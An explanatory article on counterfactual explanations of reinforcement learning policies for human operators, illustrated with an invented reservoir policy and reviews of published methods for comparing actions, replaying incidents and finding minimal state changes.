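# Explaining reinforcement learning policies to operators through counterfactual explanations

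## The operator's problem and what a counterfactual explanation is

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act, step after step, in an environment that its actions change. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action. Researchers have developed policies for many tasks, including data-centre cooling, drone navigation and server management. The most popular methods store the policy in a neural network, and a person watching the policy run can see what it does but usually cannot tell why.

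The operator supervises the running system and may follow, override or adjust the policy. Operators tend to know their plant very well but know very little about machine learning. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the situation, preferably a small one, under which the policy would have acted differently. For example, it might state how much fuller a reservoir would have had to be for the policy to open the gates.

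### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the learning program, called the agent, receives a state, which is the set of values that describe the environment at that moment. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, so the same action in the same state can lead to different states. The sequence of states and actions from one run is called a trajectory.

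In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) trained a policy to move bicycles among five docking stations in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-share scheme. The state consists of 38 values, including the number of bikes at each station, capacity, weather, type of day and recent shortages. Each action specifies a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to move, up to ten. The reward subtracts 100 for every missing bike and 0.01 for every bike moved, so one missing bike carries the same penalty as moving 10,000 bikes. Without being told which stations run short, the agent learned from these penalties to send bikes mostly from the stations with many returns to the ones that run out.

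The agent does not simply go for the largest next reward. It learns to maximise the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones scaled down:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, usually lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts 39% as much as the same reward on the next step. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, it counts 91% as much, so the agent will accept a large loss of reward now to avoid a loss later.

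The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Some methods learn the action values and pick the action with the highest one. A policy may be deterministic, with one action per state, $\pi(s)=a$, or stochastic, with a probability for each action, $\pi(a|s)$.

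The operator's first difficulty is that an action can be right because of its effect three weeks later, and today's readings may show no sign of that effect. The difficulty would exist even if the policy didn't use a neural network.

Neural networks add a second difficulty, because their decisions can't be traced to a readable rule. Some other policies can be read directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, describes policies in the form of rules, decision trees, equations and short programs. Anyone can see why such a policy acted as it did by looking up the line that applied. A neural network passes the state's values through layers of multiplications and additions, and a large share of its weights contribute to each decision. A single weight rarely stands for anything a hydrologist would recognise, so even a full printout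 of the weights would not explain the decision.

Researchers can train a readable copy of the network, but the copy can perform worse than the original. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Gajcin and Dusparic (2022; journal version 2024), describes one attempt to copy a network into a decision tree for a Mario game. Deeper trees earned more reward but were harder to read, and the tree still did not match the network.

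### What the operator has to decide

An operator who is surprised by a policy's action can follow it anyway, override it, have someone adjust the policy, or report a fault such as a dead sensor. Each choice requires different knowledge. Overriding makes sense if the action is bad in the current situation. Adjusting the policy makes sense if it would make the same mistake again, and reporting a fault makes sense if the policy is sound but is receiving bad inputs.

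The operator's problem depends on whether the operator or the agent acts. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), the software only advises. The human operator carries out every action and gives feedback, from which the AI agent is supposed to improve. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) instead study a finished agent that acts by itself and that the operator may interrupt. They add to the usual description a cost $c$ for each take-over, a number of steps $h$ for which the human then stays in control, and the human's own policy. Someone who knew all of these and the agent's policy could calculate the best rule for taking over, but the operator does not know the agent's policy. An operator who cannot predict the agent's next action will intervene too rarely, and let its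 mistakes through, or too often, and incur $c$ needlessly.

Some odd behaviour is not worth explaining. Menkes and colleagues mention a self-driving car that occasionally changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. The lane changes are suboptimal, but they don't make the trip slower or less safe, so knowing about them does little to help a driver decide when to take the wheel.

They also doubt that explanations of single decisions suit this job, since a driver can hardly read one for each state and decide on the spot whether to intervene. Instead, they show people a selection of trajectories beforehand. Their objection is sound for a car but much weaker for a reservoir whose policy decides once a day, because the operator has time to read an explanation and is responsible if a wrong decision causes a flood. Even there, an operator would probably want a general picture of the policy first,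 and then a counterfactual whenever it does something strange.

According to Gajcin and Dusparic, developers want to verify a system before deployment, catch models that rely on accidental correlations, and make sure that a malicious change to the input does not make the system fail. The survey uses as an example the 2018 accident in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. A developer would look for the parameters or input features that contributed to the failure, while a non-expert would rather know whether the car failed to recognise the pedestrian or acted as if it had the right of way.

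The survey sorts audiences into developers, experts who use a system in their work, and non-experts. An operator fits none of these neatly, being an expert on the water but a layperson on the software. Most existing methods would serve this person badly, since Gajcin and colleagues find that the majority target developers and offer low-level, task-specific insights. Saulières, following Gajcin and Dusparic, notes that counterfactual methods remain under-represented in the field.

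### Where the idea comes from

The present form of counterfactual explanations comes as much from law as from computer science. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted something that organisations could tell people about automated decisions without disclosing or explaining their algorithms, in the context of the European Union's data protection regulation. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have granted the loan if the income had been £45,000.

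A counterfactual explanation has the general form that a system gave output $p$ because certain variables had the values $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and would have given $p'$ if those variables had had the values $v_1', v_2', \dots$ and all others had stayed the same. Ideally the new values differ from the old as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues borrow the philosophers' phrase "closest possible world" for this, but leave open how to measure closeness, which philosophers have never agreed on. They also concede that the closest world is not always the most helpful one. Several different counterfactuals may help a person more than a single minimal one, because some variables are easier to change than others.

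In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy $\pi$. If it chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the explanation is a counterfactual state $s'$, close to $s$, where $\pi(s') = a' \neq a$. The new action $a'$ can be any action other than $a$, or it can be a target action, which is the one the operator expected or wanted.

Such a statement links inputs to outputs and leaves out everything in between. Wachter and colleagues do this deliberately. A modern model can consist of millions of interlocking variables, which are extremely hard to explain to a layperson in a way they can reason with, whereas a dependence on outside facts can be stated in a sentence.

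The drawback is that a counterfactual explanation describes the model, not the world. The three took the form from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. A belief can depend on a fact that has no bearing on whether the belief is true, and their example is someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. A policy's decision can depend on such a fact too. The statement "With a lower reading on the river gauge, the policy would have opened the gates" may be correct even if the gauge is broken. It gives the operator no reason to think that opening the gates would be wise, but it does show that the decision depended on the gauge, which is useful to an operator who knows the gauge is faulty.

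Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a different one next time. The first two uses carry over to operators fairly easily, but the third is harder to apply. A loan applicant can try to earn more, but an operator cannot control the rain, so if the explanation is based on the inflow, the policy may be the only thing left to change.

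### Why this rather than that

The psychological case for explanations of this kind rests largely on *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), in which the computer scientist Tim Miller surveys over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concludes that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls P the fact and Q the foil.

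The foil determines what counts as an answer. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either. A foil can also make the answer shorter. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, one need only mention the six legs. Without a contrast, one would also have to mention the eyes, the wings and the missing sting.

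Miller distinguishes the foil from the counterfactual, although some of his sources use one word for both. The foil is an outcome that did not occur, while the counterfactual is a change in the causes. For a policy, the foil is the target action, and the counterfactual state is the changed cause that would have produced it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) draws a similar distinction between contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, and counterfactual explanations, which look for a minimal change of input. It adds that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes. This would apply to a gate that is either open or shut, but not to one with ten positions.

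Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions have no foil. In their view, people ask these plain questions mostly out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a more general doubt from the philosopher Ruben, who thinks that traditional theories of explanation could handle contrasts and that the turn towards contrastive explanation was unnecessary.

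Neither objection matters much here. An operator who asks about a shut gate has usually expected an open one, and Miller and his critics agree on that kind of question. An account of one decision is also easier to produce than an account of the whole model, whichever theory of explanation is right. A greater weakness in the evidence is that Miller's review concerns how people explain everyday events and behaviour to one another, so applying it to control-room staff who question software requires a further inference.

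### One decision among many

A bank decides on an application once, whereas a reservoir policy decides every day, and yesterday's decision partly determines how full the reservoir is today. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this makes the definition of a counterfactual explanation from supervised learning (in which a model learns from labelled examples and treats each as independent) too narrow for reinforcement learning.

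They point to four differences. States in a sequence are causally linked. The causes of an action may lie in the past or in the future. Goals, competing objectives and outside events can matter alongside the state variables. Finally, supervised learning methods use a training data set to tell realistic cases from unrealistic ones, and reinforcement learning has no such data set in the usual sense. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. A good explanation of why the agent moves right would refer to the blue key it picked up some steps ago.

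A counterfactual explanation describes how an outcome would have differed if something else had been different. Defined broadly, the change may be in a state variable, the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, an outside event, or a social or legal expectation. The outcome may be a single action, a plan or an entire policy, which makes fifteen combinations. A passenger in a driverless taxi who wonders about a detour would learn little from a changed map coordinate. A more helpful explanation would be that the taxi is going to pick up another passenger, and would have taken the shorter road if its goal had been to drop off the current one first.

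A policy, as defined above, computes its action only from the current state. If the agent in the grid behaves differently once it has the blue key, the key must be part of the state. The state variables are therefore enough to explain what would have changed the current action. The past and the future matter when the operator asks how the system got into this state, or why training produced a policy like this one. The wider kinds of explanation also need something to vary, either a goal or a set of weights that the agent takes as a separate input, or a second policy trained on a different reward, and many agents have neither.

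In reinforcement learning, a state that closely resembles the original may be hard or impossible to reach from it. Researchers working on loan applications mostly treat similar cases as easy to reach. Gajcin and Dusparic show a chess position that looks very much like the original and has a different best move, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. In an AIhub interview, *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin says that two states can have similar features but be far apart in terms of execution. Chance can also prevent a course of action that should lead to the counterfactual state from reaching it.

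An explanation can look back, as in "Had your income been higher, the bank would have approved the loan," or ahead, as in "If you earn more, the bank will approve your next application." Psychologists call the second kind a prefactual and have found that the two involve different mental processes. Gajcin and Dusparic regard the difference as purely semantic for a single prediction. But the operator of a running system may want the backward version to find out where things went wrong, or the forward one to know when to expect the gates to open, and a program would need different methods to produce them.

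Gajcin and Dusparic offer concepts and a research agenda but no experiments, and their published survey reviews only two methods for generating counterfactuals in reinforcement learning. Practical applications have developed slowly since then. Gajcin and colleagues still describe earlier applications as confined to simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. They tried to go beyond these with a bike-sharing simulation, but they measured properties of the explanations and did not test whether anyone found them useful.

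### A reservoir that keeps its gates shut

Take an invented reservoir that holds 86.4 million cubic metres when full. The figure keeps the arithmetic simple: 10 cubic metres a second for a day comes to 864,000 cubic metres, or one percentage point of storage. Once a day a policy chooses between two actions, to hold (keep the gates shut) or to open them. Its state has three variables:

- storage, as a percentage of capacity
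- forecast inflow, in cubic metres a second
- the level of the river downstream, in metres

The operator sees these three values and the action. A real policy of this kind would probably be a neural network. This one is a short formula, which makes every answer easy to check, and which the operator never sees:

$$\text{score} = \text{storage} + 0.2 \times \text{forecast inflow} - 8 \times \text{river level}$$

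The policy opens the gates at a score of 90 or more and holds otherwise. The score rises when the reservoir is fuller or more water is on the way, and falls when the river downstream is high, since a release would raise the river further.

Today storage is 82%, the forecast inflow is 60 cubic metres a second, and the river level is 2.0 metres. The score is 82 + 12 − 16 = 78, and the policy holds. The reservoir is fairly full and a lot of water is coming, so the operator expected the policy to open the gates and asks why it did not. In Miller's terms, the fact is "hold" and the foil, or target action, is "open".

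One counterfactual explanation is that the policy would have opened the gates if storage had been 94%, with the same forecast and river level.

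## Choosing which question the explanation should answer

The 94% answer fits one reading of the operator's question. An operator who asks why the gates are shut may want to know when the policy will open them, or what would happen if the operator opened them by hand. After a flood, the same question usually means "what should we have done instead?" An operator who thinks the policy gives the river too much weight may want to know what a policy with other priorities would do. Researchers use the term "counterfactual explanation" for the answers to all of these questions, although a program needs different things to produce each one.

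| What the operator wants to know | Form of the answer | What the program needs | Prefer it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what state would the policy have opened the gates? | A changed state, such as 94% storage | Permission to run the policy on invented states | The operator suspects a bad reading or wants to predict the policy |
| What would follow from opening them? | Two courses of events, side by side | The policy and a simulator | The operator is deciding whether to override |
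| Which other actions would have avoided the bad outcome? | The recorded actions with a few replaced | A log, a simulator, and a way to repeat the same luck, which may take a causal model | Staff are reviewing an incident |
| What would another goal or instruction have changed? | The action or outcome under the other goal | A policy that takes the goal as an input, or a second policy, and a simulator for outcomes | The operator disagrees with the priorities |

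### Where the policy switches and what the switch would cost

An inflow of 60 cubic metres a second adds six percentage points a day to the reservoir's storage, so if the policy holds the water, storage will be 88% tomorrow. Opening the gates would release 100 cubic metres a second, for a net loss of 40, and storage would fall to 78%. If that release raises the river from 2.0 to 2.5 metres and the downstream alarm level is 2.4, opening the gates leaves ten points more free space than holding but sets off an alarm.

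The operator can't work out either answer from the other. The 94% figure is the point where the policy switches, and it gives no information about the alarm. An operator who knew only about the alarm might wrongly conclude that the policy held in order to avoid it. The alarm is a good reason to keep the gates shut, but the policy's formula contains no alarm level and no prediction about the river, so the policy would hold even if the alarm were at 3 metres.

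A changed state is also much easier to find. The program only has to feed the policy invented values and record the action, which a utility could do with a purchased policy even if the vendor keeps its workings secret. Predicting outcomes also requires a model of the water, and the predictions are only as good as that model. If the release really raised the river by 0.3 metres, the level would stay below the alarm and the comparison would favour opening.

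An operator who is deciding whether to override still needs the outcomes, because a changed state describes only the policy.

### Comparing courses of action before deciding

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn the user's question into a policy of its own. In their example, an agent crosses a grid that contains traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The program builds a foil policy that follows the suggestion as well as it can, by adding a bonus to the action values the agent has learned:

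$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ holds the learned values and $Q_I$ holds the bonus for the actions the user asked about. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the foil policy gradually returns to the learned behaviour. The program then simulates both policies with a transition model, which developers can train alongside the agent if they don't already have one. Classifiers translate the simulated states into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur under only one of the policies.

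A reservoir operator could use this to ask why the policy doesn't keep the gates open until storage is below 75%. The answer would be that storage would reach 74% in two days, but the river would be above the alarm level after each release. This question seems closer to how operators think than a question about one action on one day.

The evidence that such answers help is limited. Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which helped them more. People preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave a lot of information. But van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next move was mostly obvious, so an explanation of that move may have looked trivial. They also did not test whether anyone understood the agent better.

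In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) let the program choose the alternative action. Their method, COViz, works on a simulated highway. At each state, the program forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets the policy drive on for a few steps (seven in the study), then reloads the original state and continues with the action the agent chose. The viewer sees both futures in one video, where a red rectangle shows the alternative car moving away from the real one. The method requires saving and restoring states, which is possible in many simulators but not in a real plant.

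An agent passes through too many states to show them all, so the program ranks them by how much the two futures differ at the end:

$$Im(s_i) = \left|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

The two states in the formula are those the agent reaches after $k$ steps, one through the chosen action $p$ and the other through the alternative $q$, and $V$ is the agent's estimate of a state's value.

Amitai and colleagues asked 115 participants to work out which rewards three simulated drivers prioritized. Participants who saw only ordinary clips of the driver got 31% of the comparisons right. Those who saw the outcome of the driver's action paired with the outcome of an alternative got 42%. Those who saw bars splitting the expected return by type of reward got 45%, which was not significantly different from 42%, and those who saw both the pairs and the bars got 64%. A second study with 49 people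 gave similar figures. Seeing what would have happened apparently tells people little about an agent's priorities unless they also see its expected return from each type of reward. However, 53% of participants in the second study liked the combination least.

COViz changes only one action, and the policy may quickly undo that change, which is a weakness that matters for slow systems. When Amitai and colleagues selected states by the difference in value between actions, the agent returned to its original course so fast that the two videos were almost identical.

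The same thing happens in the reservoir. Suppose the inflow stays at 60, the river returns to 2.0 metres whenever the gates are shut, and the operator opens the gates today but leaves all later days to the policy.

| | Today | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy decides every day | 82%, hold | 88%, hold | 94%, open | 90%, hold | 96%, open |
| Operator opens today | 82%, open | 78%, hold | 84%, hold | 90%, hold | 96%, open |

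By day 4 the two futures are the same. The river passes the alarm level once in each, on day 1 if the operator opens and on day 3 if the policy decides. The one-day comparison was correct, but it made the decision look like a choice between an alarm and no alarm, when holding only postpones the alarm by two days. An operator who sees two outcomes should therefore also see how far ahead they are predicted. If the program compared outcomes four days ahead instead, the importance measure would be zero and the program would never select this decision to show. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing several alternative actions in a row, which the foil policy of van der Waa and colleagues already does.

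Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, study the setting most like a control room. An operator supervises a traffic signal and may follow or override the agent's recommendations. At each decision, the program SPOT draws 100 actions from the policy, simulates each distinct action, and repeats this from the resulting states until it has a tree three decisions deep. The agent makes a decision every five seconds, so the tree reaches 15 seconds ahead. SPOT treats the most frequently drawn path as the expected future, and the alternative path begins with the second most frequent action. It compares rewards, value estimates and queues along the two paths and condenses the result into a label (TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE) and a short summary.

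In the test, a stopped vehicle blocked a lane upstream of the sensors for ten minutes, so the agent could not detect the queue that built up. Two decisions after the blockage began, the panel's advice was INTERVENE, although the sensors showed light traffic and the agent strongly favoured the current phase. Fifty decisions later, the advice was TRUST. Gozlan and Goldman contrast the panel with SHAP, a common method that assigns each input a share of the credit for a decision but does not describe what happens next.

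The test is less impressive than it sounds because the simulated street presumably already contained the stopped vehicle, so the forecast could use a fact that neither the agent nor its sensors had. A real operator's simulator would start from the sensor readings, so it would miss the blockage too. Gozlan and Goldman give no figures on how often the panel advises INTERVENE in ordinary traffic or whether following the advice shortens waiting times, and they leave user studies to future work.

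SPOT also covers only actions that the policy sometimes takes. If the policy gives an action a probability of 0.1%, a hundred draws will miss it about nine times out of ten. The reservoir policy always takes the same action in the same state, so its tree would have a single branch, and an operator who asked about opening the gates would learn nothing. A program that supports overrides has to let the operator name the target action.

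Comparisons also take effort, since the reader has to keep the alternative in mind. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested explanations of whole policies, some complete and others written as differences from a policy the reader already knew. Complete explanations were generally more effective when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. A plain description may therefore work better than a list of differences for teaching new staff how the policy behaves overall, but the finding doesn't count against telling an operator what opening the gates would do today.

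### Looking back at an incident

Before a decision, an operator asks what would happen if the floodgates opened. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, calls this an intervention. After a flood, the operator asks whether keeping the gates shut caused it. This question is on the highest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, where Gajcin and Dusparic place counterfactual explanations. Answering the first question requires averaging over the possible weather, while the second is about the weather that actually occurred.

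Suppose the policy holds today and again tomorrow, when storage is at 88% and the forecast is still 60. A storm then brings 200 cubic metres a second for a day, enough to raise storage to 108%, so the reservoir spills. Opening on either day alone would have prevented the spill but set off the river alarm. Opening today would have left storage at 78% before the storm and 98% after it, and opening tomorrow would also have led to 98%.

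This answer depends on replaying the actual storm. With the forecast inflow of 60, nothing would have spilled under any of the three plans, and nobody would have learned anything from the review. Replaying a storm is fairly easy for a reservoir, because the gates don't affect the rain and a gauge has recorded the inflow. Replay is much harder where nobody has recorded the random events.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, deal with the harder case. They look for a sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most $k$ actions and would have led to a better total reward. To hold chance fixed, they describe each step as if nature drew a random number $U_{t,s}$ for every possible next state $s$ and then picked the state with the highest sum:

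$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\,\{\log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + U_{t,s}\}$$

The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which gives each state exactly the right probability. Nobody sees these numbers, but the state that actually followed rules many of them out. The program samples from those that remain, substitutes a different action, and works out which state would have followed.

Suppose, for example, that one treatment has a 10% risk of relapse, another has a 5% risk, and a patient relapses under the first. A fresh simulation of the other treatment gives a relapse 5% of the time. If the simulation instead keeps the random numbers consistent with what happened, the figure is 50%, because this patient is among the 10% who relapse under the first treatment, and the other treatment would have prevented half of those relapses. If the other treatment had a 20% risk, the relapse would be certain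 under this model. The observed result stays the same unless the new action makes it relatively less likely. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability and regard it as desirable.

However, no data can confirm the 50%, because a model in which chance works independently under each treatment fits the same records and gives 5%. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the causal model they chose.

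To find the best sequence, the program works backwards from the last step. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting from state $s$ with at most $c$ changes left, and let $a^{o}$ be the recorded action at that step:

$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Big\{R(s,a^{o})+\sum_{s'}P_\tau(s'|s,a^{o})\,h(s',r-1,c),\ \max_{a\neq a^{o}}\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_\tau(s'|s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big\}$$

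At each step the program either keeps the recorded action or uses one of the $k$ allowed changes to switch to the best alternative. $P_\tau$ is the transition probability conditioned on what happened in the recorded sequence $\tau$. Some uncertainty remains, so there may be several best sequences. In simulations with a lot of uncertainty, their number grew quickly with $k$, and Tsirtsis and colleagues advise keeping $k$ low.

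Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 patients who had up to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was one of eleven discussion themes. The possible improvement in expected outcome was small for most patients and exceeded 3% for only a fifth of the 73. For one patient, changing the themes of at most three sessions would have improved the expected outcome by 9.5%. The suggested changes mainly replaced exercises that question negative thoughts with ones that get the patient active, starting when the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible. People had chosen the actions here, so the method can also be used to review an operator's own decisions. The researchers did not show the explanations to the therapists. The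 method needs a small number of distinct states and actions.

An incident review sometimes needs to establish how a failure could have been avoided, rather than how to get a better total reward. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) lets the user define a failure, such as a crash or a dead plant, and searches for action sequences that avoid it. It starts from slightly altered copies of the failed sequence, then combines and mutates them over several generations. It accepts only sequences that avoid the failure when it replays the episode under the same random conditions. Among these, it ranks sequences higher if their changes are small, few and late, and if they would also work under other conditions. In the storm example, opening today and opening tomorrow both pass the replay, but both would have failed if the storm had brought more than 220 cubic metres a second. An operator should know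 this before turning either into a rule.

On a simulated highway, ACTER found a sequence of actions that avoided the crash in 89% of 247 failures, and on average these sequences worked in 85% of other traffic conditions. The best of five simpler methods found one in 53% of failures. However, the simpler methods could change only one action, and the researchers had them try random replacements because they were built to find important moments. In a second test, growing a tomato plant by watering and harvesting it, ACTER found a sequence for all 62 failures. Gajcin and Dusparic write that it was again the most robust to changed conditions, but their results list a certainty of 0.0 for every method that found any sequence. If that figure is right, the advice would have saved the plant only in the weather that actually occurred, so it could help explain that failure but could not guide the next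 season. In a user study, the sequences did not help people diagnose or correct crashes better than simpler explanations did.

Many controls are continuous, like a valve or a dose. If the reservoir's gates could release any amount and the river rose in proportion, a release of 60 cubic metres a second would keep storage at 82% and the river at 2.3 metres, below the alarm. A comparison of "hold" and "open" would never turn up this option. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, train a second policy to produce such alternatives. It learns to maximise $G(\tau') - \lambda D$, where $G(\tau')$ is the total reward of the new sequence, $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from the recorded actions, and $D$ measures the departure:

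$$D = \sum_{i} \frac{|a_{i}-a'_{i}|}{|a_{i}|+\delta}$$

Each change is measured relative to the original action, and the small number $\delta$ prevents division by zero. This suits insulin doses better than gates, because a shut gate has an action of zero, and even a slight opening would count as an enormous change unless $\delta$ is fairly large.

Users can also require specific actions in certain states, for example to follow a doctor's orders or a plant's operating rules. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, one recorded hour of insulin dosing earned a reward of 12.8. The program found a similar hour of dosing that earned 13.7 and followed the rule of injecting 0.03 units whenever blood glucose was below 100 milligrams per decilitre.

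Dong and colleagues compared their method with rerunning the original policy from the same starting point. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, rerunning the policy gave a better outcome for 61% of the test sequences, and the new method did so for 81%. The latter figure fell to 31% when a rule required the engines to stay off at low sideways speeds, so a badly chosen rule can leave few good alternatives. The test sets were small, with 12 sequences in Lunar Lander and 18 in the diabetes simulator. The method needs no causal model, which Dong and colleagues present as an advantage, but without one it doesn't hold chance fixed. In a random environment, a better outcome may be partly due to better luck, and a reviewer couldn't tell how much.

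### Changing the goal or the instruction

Sometimes an operator understands the action and its consequences and still disagrees. In a grid example from Gajcin and Dusparic, the agent crosses ice because that is the fastest way to the goal, despite a small risk of a large penalty. The useful explanation is that the agent prioritises speed over safety. In the reservoir, training that gave less weight to the river would have produced a different formula. If that formula subtracted 2 points per metre instead of 8, today's score would be 82 + 12 − 4 = 90, and the policy would open the gates.

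Two trained policies may disagree simply because one is worse. A method in Gajcin and Dusparic's survey treats a disagreement as a matter of preference only if both policies are confident in their choices, assign about equal value to the current state, and assign about equal value to the outcomes after each policy is followed for some steps. The same check would help an operator decide whether a rival policy has different priorities or was just badly trained.

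A controller built on a language model takes its goal in words, so the operator can change the goal without training a second policy. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies such a controller in a mobile network. The operator types an instruction, the language model turns it into settings for a base station, the network returns measurements of speed and delay, and the model writes a report. The operator can then ask what the report would have been with a different instruction.

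The method again depends on keeping the randomness the same. A language model picks each word partly at random, and the system can store the random numbers it used. The network's random conditions are unknown, so a neural network trained on simulator runs estimates them from the measurements. The system then gives the language model the new instruction with the old random numbers, runs the resulting settings through the simulator under the estimated conditions, and has the language model write a new report.

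In 100 tests, the method's average error in predicted data speed was 0.15. Rerunning the network with the new instruction gave an error of 0.28 because the random conditions changed, even though the rerun used the network itself and not a simplified simulator. A second language model judged the method's report closest to the true one in 92 cases and the rerun's report closest in the other 8. The program can also estimate the conditions several times and return a small set of reports, calibrated to contain at least one adequate report with a probability the operator chooses.

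These results probably overstate how well the method works. The "real" network was a simulation, and the simulator was a simplified version of the same software. The calibration also needs examples with a known true answer. Farzaneh and colleagues obtained these by rerunning the network with the same random seed, which no operator can do with a physical network. The changed instructions altered only the scheduling method, the number of devices, the traffic load or the duration of a run. Most of these are settings or conditions, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when an operator asks for a different goal.

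## Finding the smallest change that alters the action

Counterfactual explanation programs usually look for the state closest to the actual one in which the policy would have acted differently, to help the operator see where the policy switches. For example, a reservoir policy might keep the gates closed when it would have opened them at 94% storage, at 100%, or at 90% with a forecast inflow of 80 cubic metres a second. All three statements about when it would have opened them are correct, but the operator learns little about the switching point from the one about 100%.

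### The problem and its penalised form

Let $s$ be the actual state, $s'$ a candidate, $a'$ the target action and $d$ a measure of distance between states. The program has to solve

$$\min_{s'}\; d(s,s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(s')=a'$$

If the operator has no particular action in mind, the condition becomes $\pi(s')\neq\pi(s)$. The two conditions are equivalent for the reservoir, which has only two actions, but they differ a lot when there are many actions. In their bike-sharing simulation, Gajcin and colleagues accepted any change of action because the agent chooses among so many combinations of stations and bike numbers. The answer may then describe a state in which the agent moves seven bikes instead of eight, which hardly anyone would ask about. An operator whose gate has ten positions should therefore name the position they expected.

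With a continuous action, such as a release of any size, almost every change of state alters the action a little. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, therefore require the action to change by more than a threshold:

$$|\pi(s)-\pi(s')|>\delta$$

Suppose the reservoir policy released 5 cubic metres a second for every point of score above 70, so that today's release is 40. With $\delta$ at 20, the score has to rise or fall by just over 4 points, so either 77% or 87% storage would qualify. With $\delta$ at 50, the score has to rise by just over 10 points, because a release of 40 cannot fall by 50. The answer depends largely on the threshold. An operator who expected a bigger release should also specify the direction.

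The methods that train neural networks work by following slopes, and they can't easily handle a strict condition on the action. Wachter and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

$$\arg\min_{s'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(s')-y'\big)^2+d(s,s')$$

Here $f$ is a number that the model computes while making its decision, $y'$ is the target value for that number, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty for missing the target. The program solves for $s'$ with a small $\lambda$, then repeats with larger values of $\lambda$ until $f$ is close enough to $y'$.

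For the reservoir, $f$ is the score and $y'$ is 90. Suppose only storage may change, and the distance is the change divided by 10. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the best answer is 89% storage, where the policy still chooses to hold, because going further would add more distance than it saves in penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 the answer is 93.5%, and with $\lambda$ at 1 it is 93.95%. As $\lambda$ grows, the answer approaches 94% but never reaches it, so the program should aim slightly past the threshold and then run the policy on the result to check that the action has changed.

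A low $\lambda$ can greatly reduce the share of candidates that produce the intended action. For one agent driving on a simulated highway, Samadi and colleagues found that this share was 97% with $\lambda$ at 0.99, 84% at 0.5, and 22% at 0.1. The candidates at 0.1 were closer to the original states, but most of them weren't counterfactual states. An average distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how many candidates produced the intended action.

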